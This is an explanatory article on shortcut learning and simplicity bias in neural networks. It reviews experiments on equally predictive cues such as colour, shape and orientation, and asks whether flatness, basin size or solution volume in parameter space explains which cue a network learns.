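# Which shortcut cues a neural network learns, and how parameter-space geometry may explain it

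## Shortcut cues, simplicity bias and parameter space

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to rely on a property of its input that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on pictures of cows in a pasture but badly on pictures of cows on a beach. A cue is any property of the input that predicts the label. In this example, the grass is the shortcut cue, and the cow's shape, which the designer wanted the network to use, is the core cue.

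When several cues predict the label equally well, networks tend to learn the same one across training runs, usually one that seems simple, such as colour. This fits a wider pattern called simplicity bias, in which trained networks tend to compute simple functions even when more complex ones would fit the training data just as well. Researchers disagree about the cause. One geometric proposal is that far more parameter settings produce a network that uses a simple cue than one that uses a complex cue, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple cue.

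### What training leaves open

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. An image classifier takes in pixel values, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a score for each possible label. Training starts with random weights (the initialisation). A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

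The loss depends only on a network's outputs for the training examples, so two networks that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if one uses colour and the other uses shape. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using only spurious cues. They add that inputs and labels alone may not be enough to determine which cue a model should use.

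For example, suppose that objects come in three colours and three shapes. Of the nine possible combinations, the training data contain only three: red triangles with label 1, green squares with label 2 and blue circles with label 3. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran their experiments on data of this kind in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They call it a diagonal dataset because the training combinations lie on the diagonal of the colour-shape grid.

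| | Triangle | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 (in training) | colour: 1, shape: 2 | colour: 1, shape: 3 |
| Green | colour: 2, shape: 1 | 2 (in training) | colour: 2, shape: 3 |
| Blue | colour: 3, shape: 1 | colour: 3, shape: 2 | 3 (in training) |

Each of the six remaining cells could receive any of three labels without affecting the training loss, so 3^6 = 729 complete labellings fit the training data perfectly. One follows colour in every cell, one follows shape in every cell, and 62 follow colour in some cells and shape in others. The other 665 give at least one object a label that matches neither its colour nor its shape, such as 3 for a red square. With four colours and four shapes, there would be more than 16 million perfect labellings.

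Testing which labelling a network has learned requires an off-diagonal sample, meaning an object whose cues disagree. A network that labels a red square 1 has followed colour, and one that labels it 2 has followed shape. A network's unbiased accuracy for colour is its score over all nine cells when colour is treated as the correct answer. The pure colour rule scores nine out of nine on this measure and three out of nine on the corresponding measure for shape.

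If training picked one of the 729 labellings at random, the pure colour rule would come up about once in 729 runs. The average score for either cue would be five out of nine, because three cells are guaranteed and a third of the other six would match by chance. The training data therefore don't explain why a network would score near 100 percent for colour every time. The grid doesn't explain it either, since swapping the words "colour" and "shape" leaves the table's structure unchanged. A consistent preference for colour must come from how colour and shape appear in pixels, from the network, or from the way it is trained.

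### Shortcuts in practice

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term "shortcut learning" its current use in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They classify decision rules by how far they generalize. Some rules fit the training data but fail on anything new. Others also work on new examples from the same source, which is all that a standard benchmark tests. A shortcut is a rule of this second kind that fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work.

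Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues would have solved the task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. The architecture therefore limits which cues a network can learn.

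The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the same work, says that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either. This is true of the data. But the article also says that networks always learn the easiest solution, and the two statements are consistent only if something besides the data makes one solution easier.

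Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell which cue a network uses. The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports tests of a commercial tagging system on photographs of cows. The system's top tag for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with 99 percent confidence, but none of its top five tags for a cow on a beach was an animal. This example is anecdotal, but the paper also reports a controlled measurement using wildlife cameras fixed at twenty sites. A classifier made errors on 19 percent of new pictures from the sites where it had trained and 41 percent of pictures from sites it had never seen. Backgrounds are a likely cause but may not be the only one, because cropping the pictures to the animal lowered both error rates but left the rate at unseen sites more than twice the rate at training sites.

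The medical case is better documented. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2 percent of its scans and the other in 1.2 percent. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. Ranking scans by hospital system alone scored 0.861. A network trained on the pooled scans scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. Another network, trained to identify which hospital system a scan came from, was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. In the most telling experiment, Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that only the pneumonia rates differed between the two systems. A tenfold difference in those rates raised the network's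 score on new scans from the two systems, but not at the third.

Newer models still rely on shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to real chest X-rays, and every diagnostic model tested also changed its predictions for other diseases. Some of these changes are legitimate, since the generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else, but it is hard to see why added fluid in the lungs should change the prediction for a hernia.

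The idea is much older than the name. Statisticians and engineers had discussed parts of it as covariate shift and dataset bias, and programmers passed on the "tank legend", a story about a classifier that learned to recognize the weather in its photographs instead of the tanks. Psychologists speak of the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. They also know of a problem in animals that closely resembles the nine-cell problem. An animal that has linked a flash of light with food sometimes fails to link a second, equally predictive signal with it.

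*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two image classifiers trained on the same standard dataset and finds that they used different cues to recognise horses. The first, which was not a neural network, relied heavily on a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The second, a neural network trained on other images and then fine-tuned on this dataset, relied on the horse and rider, though it had learned a different artefact for aeroplanes.

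### Solutions as regions of parameter space

The geometric account treats each possible setting of a network's weights as a point in parameter space. If a network has only two weights, this space is a flat map, and the loss at each point can be drawn as its height. The result is a loss landscape, with hills where the network does badly and valleys where it does well. A real network has thousands to billions of weights, and its parameter space has as many dimensions, but the loss still defines a landscape over it.

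The solution set for a dataset is the set of all weight settings where the loss is zero, or below some small threshold. In the nine-cell example it divides into 729 separate parts, one per labelling, because each weight setting computes only one labelling. These parts can differ in size, and the geometric account depends on that. Picking a labelling uniformly at random would give the colour rule a 1 in 729 chance, but picking weights uniformly at random from the solution set would give it a chance equal to the share of the set that computes it, which could be nearly all.

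Solutions are rarely isolated points. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) argues that with K weights and N training examples, the loss imposes at most N constraints, so the weights can move locally in at least K − N directions without changing the loss. In other directions the loss rises, quickly or slowly. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights move away from a solution. *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and links such regions to simple networks.

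Small differences in flatness multiply across weights into large differences in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as flat along each of n weights fills 2^n times the volume. For a hundred weights, that is a factor of about 10^30. But flatness describes the surroundings of only one solution, while cue choice depends on the total volume of all solutions that use the cue, so many sharp minima can together fill more volume than one flat one.

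Measuring volume also requires a rule for weighting parameter space, because a region of equivalent solutions can extend to infinity. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged, and this rescaling can be repeated without limit. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, weight each part of parameter space by how likely the random initialisation is to land there. The volume of a region is then the probability that randomly initialised weights fall in it before any training.

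Writers on this subject often use "basin" for two different things. One is the low-loss region around a solution. The other is the basin of attraction, which is all the starting points from which training ends in that kind of solution. The first is like a lake, and the second is like its catchment, all the land from which water runs down into the lake. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish the two, whereas Fan and colleagues use "basin" for the low-loss region.

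Training starts at a random point, usually far from any solution. How often it ends with a colour rule depends on the catchment of the colour solutions, meaning the set of starting points that lead to them, and partly on chance in the random batches. Solution volume measures the size of the low-loss region, and a small region can have a large catchment. A measurement of volume is therefore relevant to cue choice only if one assumes that larger low-loss regions have correspondingly larger catchments. The volume hypothesis, the claim that training finds certain solutions mainly because they fill more of the low-loss region, makes this assumption.

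The usual explanation for why colour solutions would be more numerous is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A one-line program can print "01" a thousand times, but a program that prints the results of a thousand coin flips generally has to contain the whole list. On the nine-cell grid, "return the colour's number" and "return the shape's number" are equally short, and an irregular labelling takes longer to describe. When the input is an image, the colour rule is simpler, because reading a colour takes little more than averaging some pixels, while reading a shape requires comparing pixels in different places, wherever the object happens to be. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use stand-ins, such as the number of weights in the smallest network that can learn the cue.

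### Four candidate answers

Geirhos and colleagues list architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation as influences on what is easy for a network to learn, but they don't settle how these combine. There are four more specific possible explanations for why networks repeatedly learn the same cue when the data favour none.

The first explanation, abundance, is that networks learn simple cues because more of parameter space computes them. An upper bound on how often random weights produce a complex function supports this idea.

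*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the speed account, in which the network learns some cues sooner than others and, once an early cue has reduced the loss, has little gradient left for learning the rest.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network behaves like an efficient compressor. On this view, it relies on a simple cue while data are scarce and switches to a more complex one only when the dataset is large enough for that cue's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity.

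The last answer concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on the same set of digit images, in which a planted pixel also gave away the label. Networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, relied more on the pixel.

These answers are compatible, since a cue could be both abundant and quick to learn. The compression account applies mainly when one cue predicts better than another, which the diagonal dataset rules out by design. Abundance and speed can be tested separately by replacing gradient descent with random sampling, drawing weights until some fit the data. The preference for colour should persist under random sampling if it depends on abundance, but weaken or vanish if it depends on speed.

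## Training on equally predictive cues

Abundance, learning speed, compression and the optimiser have all been proposed as causes of a network's preference for some cues over others, but the first question is how strong and consistent that preference is. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) and Shah and colleagues (2020) both trained networks on equally predictive cues. Scimeca and colleagues' 2021 test fits the question most closely because it compares several cues at once under equal conditions.

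### The card-sorting test

Scimeca and colleagues call their test WCST-ML, short for Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners. The original is a clinical test of how flexibly people can change the rule by which they sort cards. WCST-ML borrows the idea of cards that fit several rules at once, but not the change of rule. A network trains on a diagonal dataset and then has to label off-diagonal samples.

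The test works with any number of cues, K, as long as each takes the same number of values, L. The nine-cell grid of colours and shapes has K = 2 and L = 3. With K = 4 and L = 3, the grid has 3^4 = 81 cells, and the training images come from only three of them. Every class has the same number of images. If a network prefers one cue, then, the reason can't be that the cue correlates more strongly with the label, or that one class is so common that the network does well by learning whatever identifies it.

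Suppose that the values of each cue are numbered from 1 to L, and that i_k is the value of cue k in a given cell. The unbiased accuracy of a network f for cue k is then

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

where the sum runs over all the cells and X is a random image from the cell. The published formula divides by L^k, with a small k, which must be a misprint. With four cues of three values each, it would allow a score of 27 for the first cue. The number of cells is L^K, and dividing by that gives an ordinary average.

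A network that fully follows one cue scores exactly 1/L for every other cue, which is why the pure colour rule scores three out of nine for shape. A network that follows colour gets the shape right only where colour and shape have the same number. Each shape is equally common with every colour, so this happens in exactly one of every L cells. On the 81-cell grid, that is 27 cells, or 33.3 percent. No network can therefore score 100 percent for two cues.

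Scores between these extremes are harder to interpret. For example, with three cues of two values each, a network that took a majority vote would get every training image right and score 75 percent for all three cues. A network that guessed at random would score 1/L for every cue, the same score a colour-follower gets for shape, but unlike the colour-follower it would also fail on the diagonal images.

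### Colour first, then scale

Scimeca and colleagues applied the test to two sets of images. DSprites consists of simple symbols on a black background, in every combination of three shapes, six scales, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. They added four colours, for a total of 2,949,120 images, and gave the same orientation label to rotations that look identical, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. The cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, while position varied at random. Since DSprites has only three shapes, L was 3. UTKFace contains photographs of faces with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. Its gender label has two values, so L was 2.

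They trained three kinds of network on each set: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They repeated the experiments ten times with different initial weights.

On DSprites, all three kinds of network scored close to 100 percent for colour, with little variation between runs. The fully connected network and the Vision Transformer scored about 33.3 percent for each of the other cues, which is what a network using only colour would score. ResNet20's answers also reflected scale, shape and orientation, in that order. So when colour predicts the label, only the ResNet20 results show how the other cues rank.

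Scimeca and colleagues found broader support for this in a second experiment, where they let colour vary at random so that it was still visible but no longer useful. All three architectures then relied most on scale, then shape, then orientation. This also rules out the possibility that the networks hadn't relied on scale earlier because they couldn't learn it.

The results on faces were less clear-cut. All three architectures scored highest for ethnicity, then gender, then age, although the fully connected network varied more between runs. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, gender scored highest. But none of the three cues accounted for the networks' near-perfect accuracy on diagonal images. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned another, unlabelled cue. That is plausible, but a network that combined several labelled cues would produce much the same pattern,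 as the majority vote illustrates.

Scimeca and colleagues interpret the preference for ethnicity as a preference for skin colour, which would make it the counterpart of the colour preference on DSprites. In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) found results consistent with this. They trained 100 copies of another convolutional network, ResNet-18, on each of three diagonal datasets: 34,998 DSprites images, 1,634 UTKFace images and 2,914 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The two CelebA cues were pale skin and an oval face. All 100 networks trained on each dataset scored highest for the same cue, which was colour on DSprites, ethnicity on UTKFace and pale skin on CelebA. This count includes only each network's highest score, so it would not reveal partial use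 of other cues.

The follow-up study also tried to push networks away from the preferred cue. The 100 networks were trained together with an extra loss term, tested in five versions, that rewarded them for giving different answers on off-diagonal images. Depending on the version, 84 to 99 percent of the networks still scored highest for colour, and 62 to 94 percent for ethnicity. The preference for colour evidently persisted under considerable direct pressure, at least on these images.

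### Decoding cues from inside the network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already trained networks on pairs of equally predictive cues, but in their image experiments they examined the networks' internal activity instead of their answers. They made 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In one training set, shape and colour always went together and texture was irrelevant, while in another, shape and texture went together and colour was irrelevant. Each training set had 4,900 images and used seven values of each cue.

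After training, they froze the network and fitted a decoder, a linear classifier that identifies a cue from the activity of one of the network's upper layers. If the decoder is accurate, the network represents the cue in an accessible form. They did this for two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50.

When shape and colour both predicted the label, the decoder could identify colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode. The order was the same for ResNet-50. In some layers, the less decodable cue was harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label correctly.

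The order was already present in untrained networks of both architectures, where colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that examining an untrained network may be a low-compute way to predict which cues it will use once trained.

Three cues are few for establishing such a rule, and the experiments covered only two of the three possible pairs. The finding also fits more than one explanation. If random weights already make colour easy to read, gradient descent has less to change before the network can use colour, as the speed account proposes. But the same fact could mean that a large share of all weight settings make colour easy to read, which is closer to the abundance account.

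In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 bits instead of images so that they could define difficulty exactly. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from one half of the string. The hard cue, in the other half, depended on whether two bits differed, a function (XOR) that no single linear layer can compute. The hard cue agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and they varied how often the easy cue did. This time they tested the networks' answers, by making one cue uninformative and measuring how well the network did with the other. A small fully connected network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue agreed with the label only 80 percent of the time.

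When the easy cue was right only 65 percent of the time, the network still learned it first. Its use of the easy cue rose early in training, then fell as it learned the hard cue and came to rely mainly on that. This supports the speed account more directly than the decoding results do, because it shows the order of learning.

Hermann and Lampinen also compared the internal representations of separately trained networks. Two networks that had learned the hard cue resembled each other less than two that had learned the easy one, perhaps because there are several ways to compute XOR. Many different kinds of solution can together fill only a small part of parameter space, so this variety doesn't show that complex solutions take up more of it.

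### Networks that ignored half the image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reported a more extreme preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In their best-known dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, half of each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST and the other half is a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class combines a zero with a car, and every image in the second combines a one with a truck. A network can therefore learn the task from either half.

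Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. To find out which half a network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. They measured how well the network's outputs still separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Replacing the photographs left every network at 1.0, but replacing the digits reduced the scores to between 0.50 and 0.54. The results were the same with digits 1 and 4, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

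The networks could have learned to classify the photographs. One of the four, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy without the digits. The test is slightly unbalanced, however. Both halves predict the label perfectly in the training data, but a network would misclassify about one new image in twenty if it relied on the photographs and almost none if it relied on the digits.

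The preference for digits persists when there are more classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports an experiment with all ten classes of each collection, in which a ResNet-18 was trained to predict the photographs' labels. On test images, its answers matched the digits about 99 percent of the time. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that gets networks to use the CIFAR photographs.

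A digit seems obviously simpler than a photograph of a car, but MNIST-CIFAR provides no measure of the difference. Shah and colleagues therefore also built datasets of plain numbers, in which they could define simplicity as the smallest number of cuts needed to separate the classes. In their basic dataset, each example consisted of 50 numbers. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separated the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating the classes with any one of these numbers took four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to predict the label.

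Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied entirely on the single-cut cue. Randomising the 49 banded cues together did not affect their performance. A wider network also ignored 249 banded cues. When Shah and colleagues removed the single-cut cue, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the banded cues and reached 100 percent accuracy.

In a variation that serves as a control, Shah and colleagues made all 50 cues equally complex, with five bands each, and trained several networks from different random weights. The networks learned different cues, as one would expect if chance decided the choice. The choice was consistent only when the cues differed in complexity, which is good evidence that complexity, and not some other regularity in the set-up, explains the consistency in these data.

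The preference can also make a network less accurate. In another dataset, the simple cue could give at most 95 percent accuracy, while each of 49 more complex, seven-band cues could give 100 percent. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and tried 180 combinations of training settings for each. Even the best versions relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95 percent on new data. If the compression account is right, 40,000 examples were too few for the networks to switch to a more complex cue, although that many were enough to learn the seven-band cues when the simple one was absent.

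Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contained one single-cut cue, one three-band cue and many columns of random noise. After a few gradient steps, the weights on the single-cut cue were larger than those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band cue had barely changed. Because the proof follows gradient descent step by step, it explains the preference by the path of training, without using the number of solutions of each kind.

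In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues first trained a network on banded cues alone, then mixed its weights with random ones and trained the result on data that also contained the simple cue. When random weights made up at least half of the mixture, the network ended up relying only on the simple cue. Even the unmixed network, which already relied on banded cues, came to use the simple cue as well. Training evidently leads networks to the simple cue from a wide range of starting points, including some partway towards a complex solution.

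### What the rankings depend on

The ranking of colour before orientation applies to the particular colours and orientations in the dataset. White, red, green and blue are very different from one another, but orientation is continuous, and Scimeca and colleagues divided it into three intervals with equal numbers of images. Two symbols whose orientations differ by only a few degrees can therefore have different labels. The ranking might well have been different if the colours had been three neighbouring shades of red and the orientations three widely separated angles.

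The same problem affects the faces. Dividing age into two intervals puts people of almost the same age into different classes, whereas ethnicity is labeled with separate categories, of which the test keeps two. The more distinct those two groups look in photographs, the more easily a network can tell them apart. Other researchers make similar choices when building such datasets. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) bases its vision experiments on those of Hermann and Lampinen but uses simpler shapes and textures and leaves out the random rotation. According to the paper, these changes probably make the task slightly easier but are unlikely to change the results much.

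The evidence on architectures is good but limited. Three very different kinds of network all preferred colour, so the preference is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of convolution. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues goes further, stating that the order colour, scale, shape, orientation holds regardless of both architecture and training algorithm. The original experiments don't support the claim about training algorithms very well, because Scimeca and colleagues never trained the same architecture with more than one optimiser. They trained the fully connected network and ResNet20 with Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, and the Vision Transformer with SGD.

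The difference between the fully connected network and ResNet20 can't come from the optimiser, since both used Adam. But any difference between the Vision Transformer and the other two could come from the architecture or the optimiser. Shah and colleagues varied only the optimiser, training the same small network on their numerical data with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a method related to Adam. The network relied completely on the simple cue each time. This is some evidence that the choice of optimiser matters little, but they tested only three optimisers, on data far simpler than images. A shared ranking also doesn't mean that architectures are equally prone to shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* describes convolutional networks, fully connected networks and Vision Transformers as differing in this respect.

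Equal predictiveness is also artificial, because cues outside the laboratory differ in how well they predict the label and in how easily a network can extract them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* finds that both differences affect which cue the network uses. The diagonal dataset makes the cues equally predictive, but it can't show why a network still prefers one of them. A network that relies on colour because colour solutions fill more of parameter space would get the same score as one that relies on colour because it learned colour first. Scimeca and colleagues therefore also examined the loss landscape around each kind of solution.

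A network may represent a cue that has no influence on its answers. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this point about tests that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. These tests show which cue the network follows when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on each when they agree. A network that answers by texture may still represent shape in its intermediate layers.

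Hermann and Lampinen found both situations using decoders. In their image networks, the cues the network did not favor were often still partly decodable, so another classifier could in principle have used them. In networks trained on strings of bits, the decoders could reliably identify the hard cue only when the network was using it, and more powerful, non-linear decoders did little better.

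## Measuring the loss landscape around each solution

Scimeca and colleagues looked in parameter space for the cause of the colour preference. They first worked out how the solutions for different cues relate to one another.

On the nine-cell grid of colours and shapes, a network solves the diagonal dataset if it labels the three training cells correctly. A colour solution has to give the colour's number in all nine cells, and a shape solution has to give the shape's number. The loss over several cells is the average of their individual losses, none of which can be negative, so it is zero only if every cell's loss is zero. The solution set for a group of cells is therefore the overlap of the solution sets for each cell, and adding cells can shrink it but never enlarge it.

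Every colour solution also solves the diagonal dataset, because the colour task includes the three diagonal cells with the same labels. The same is true of every shape solution. But no network can be both, because it would have to label a red square 1 and 2 at once. This holds even if solutions may contain some errors. The two tasks disagree in six of the nine cells, and any answer in those cells is wrong for at least one task, so a network's error rates on the two tasks must add up to at least two thirds and can't both be below one third.

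The other networks in the diagonal solution set follow neither cue throughout, and they account for 727 of the 729 possible labellings. These relations are the same for colour as for shape, so they don't explain the preference. They do make the abundance explanation more precise. If it is right, colour solutions should fill a much larger share of the diagonal solution set than, say, orientation solutions. Scimeca and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the flatness of the loss, the size of the basins of attraction and the paths between solutions.

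### Flatness, basins and paths

They first needed an example of each kind of solution. Training on the diagonal dataset almost always produces a network that uses the preferred cue, so they could not get one that used orientation this way. Instead, they trained the orientation network on the full dataset, which contains every combination of cue values, with orientation as the label. They also trained the networks for the other cues on the full dataset, each with its own cue as the label, to keep the amount of data equal.

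This makes the data comparable but not the tasks. If a harder task leads to larger weights, for example, the larger weights will look like a property of the cue. The orientation solution may also have been inexact. In a separate experiment in the same paper, networks with up to 273,000 parameters all had at least 1 percent training error on the orientation labels.

To visualize the loss around a ResNet20 solution, Scimeca and colleagues chose two random directions in parameter space, moved the weights along combinations of them, and plotted the diagonal loss at each point as a height. The surface around the colour solution was wide and flat, while the orientation solution lay in a narrower, steeper valley. On the face photographs, the surface around the ethnicity solution was only slightly flatter than the one around the age solution.

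Two directions are very few for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Scimeca and colleagues also measured the average rise in loss at 100 random points a fixed distance from each solution. For short distances, this estimates the average curvature over all directions. The loss again rose fastest around the orientation solution. On faces, it rose fastest around the gender solution, even though networks prefer gender to age. Ranking the cues by flatness therefore does not fully match the order in which networks prefer them.

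Average curvature is also a poor guide to volume. Suppose one solution has a curvature of 1 in each of two directions, while another has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The second solution's average curvature is about 50 times as high, but the area with loss below a given level is the same for both, because it depends on the product of the curvatures, which is 1 in each case. A few high-curvature directions can dominate the average, while the many nearly flat ones barely affect it, even though they matter just as much for volume.

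Scimeca and colleagues next studied basins of attraction. They took a solution that used a given cue, changed its weights by a certain amount, trained the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and checked which cue it then used. They treated the size of the change at which the network stopped using its original cue as the size of that cue's basin.

Networks that started near the colour solution still followed colour after large changes, while those that started near the shape, scale and orientation solutions shifted towards colour as the changes grew. The basins ranked colour, shape, scale, orientation, which matches the order of preference except that shape and scale are swapped. On faces, the basins ranked ethnicity, gender, age, the same as the order of preference. But the face networks had not returned to a clear cue after 50 epochs, so longer training might have changed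 the result.

The large basin for colour is less informative than it seems, because a big enough random change to the weights leaves the network close to a random starting point. Training on these images from such a point was already known to produce colour solutions. The new information is how far the other solutions could be moved before training led to colour instead.

This experiment at least examines the catchment, but because it relies on training, it can't separate the abundance of colour solutions from learning speed. A network might return to colour because colour solutions surround it, or because gradient descent learns colour fastest from almost any starting point. The same ambiguity affects Shah and colleagues' experiment with partly randomised weights.

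The measured distances also give no usable estimate of the basins' relative volumes. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1 percent multiplies its volume by more than 10^1,000. Basins are unlikely to be balls, and the experiment doesn't reveal their shape.

Finally, Scimeca and colleagues looked for paths between solutions that used different cues. They used a quadratic Bézier curve, which has the form

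γ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ₁₂ + t² θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two solutions, t runs from 0 to 1, and θ₁₂ is a third setting of the weights, towards which the curve bends. The aim is to choose θ₁₂ so that the diagonal loss stays near zero along the whole curve. Because the two solution sets don't overlap, the network must stop following the first cue at some point on the curve. Scimeca and colleagues reasoned that the cue the network follows for more of the curve probably has more solutions.

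The network usually switched cues once, and quickly. On the curve from colour to orientation, it followed colour until it was close to the orientation solution. On the curve from ethnicity to gender, it followed ethnicity over the longer stretch.

The share of one curve that lies in the colour or orientation region is weak evidence of that region's volume. The usual way to find θ₁₂ is also to train networks along the curve, here on the diagonal dataset, and training on that dataset is known to favour colour. Networks along most of the curve might therefore rely on colour even if orientation had just as many solutions.

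Colour came out ahead of orientation in all three experiments, which is some evidence that the difference in the landscape is real. But all three depend on solutions found by training on different labels, and the basin and path experiments also use gradient descent, whose bias is what we are trying to explain. Researchers have since tried to estimate volume directly, without gradient training.

### The rescaling objection

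*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ enormously in flatness. This is a further problem with flatness, and more sampling cannot fix it.

Two solutions can differ in sharpness even when they compute the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by w₂. It should output 1 when the input is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Any two positive weights whose product is 1 give zero loss. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both qualify, and they give the same output for every input. But if w₂ increases by 0.1, the first network outputs 1.1 and its loss is 0.01, while the second outputs 2 and its loss is 1. By this test, the second solution is a hundred times as sharp.

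Rescaling whole layers has the same effect in larger networks of this type. Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make the steepest curvature around almost any minimum arbitrarily large. In principle, one could rescale a colour solution until it was sharper than an orientation solution, and it would still follow colour. Rescaling would also alter the result of the basin experiment, because a change of a given size has more effect on a layer with small weights.

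The two-weight example also shows why volume needs a rule for weighting parameter space. The output lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in a strip between the curves w₁w₂ = 0.9 and w₁w₂ = 1.1. The strip gets thinner as w₁ grows, but it never ends. Its area is about 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, and another 0.46 between 10 and 100. Each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, except when a whole layer is zero. Scherlis and Belrose's weighting avoids this problem because it counts regions with very large weights for almost nothing.

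One reply is that training rarely leads to such lopsided weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling a network partway through training made its sharpness jump, but further SGD quickly brought it down. This suggests that flatness can still be a reasonable way to compare networks trained in similar ways. However, rescaling did not change the probability that random weights would compute the network's function, so volume, measured as this probability, is the more fundamental quantity.

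Another reply is to define flatness so that rescaling can't affect it. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) does this by combining the curvature with the size of the weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature in the direction of w₁ is 2w₂². Multiplying it by w₁² gives 2 for every solution, however unequal the two weights are.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose a more general measure. It uses the Fisher information matrix, G, which describes how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, their measure is

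S = tr(G⁻¹H)

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Rewriting the weights in different coordinates changes G and H in matching ways, and the changes cancel.

This works only if G has an inverse. In a network that allows rescaling, some changes to the weights leave every output the same, so G is zero in those directions and has no inverse. Ahmed and colleagues assume that G has an inverse. In their experiments, they keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to it, and they acknowledge that the resulting measure is only approximately unaffected by rescaling. They also argue that SGD favours minima that are flat by their measure, but they point out that the probability of ending up around a given minimum in their derivation depends only on H, the ordinary curvature.

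*Flatness After All?* (2025) argues more generally that flatness has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure distances in parameter space. The right choice depends on the purpose, and that choice can determine whether a flat or a sharp minimum is better.

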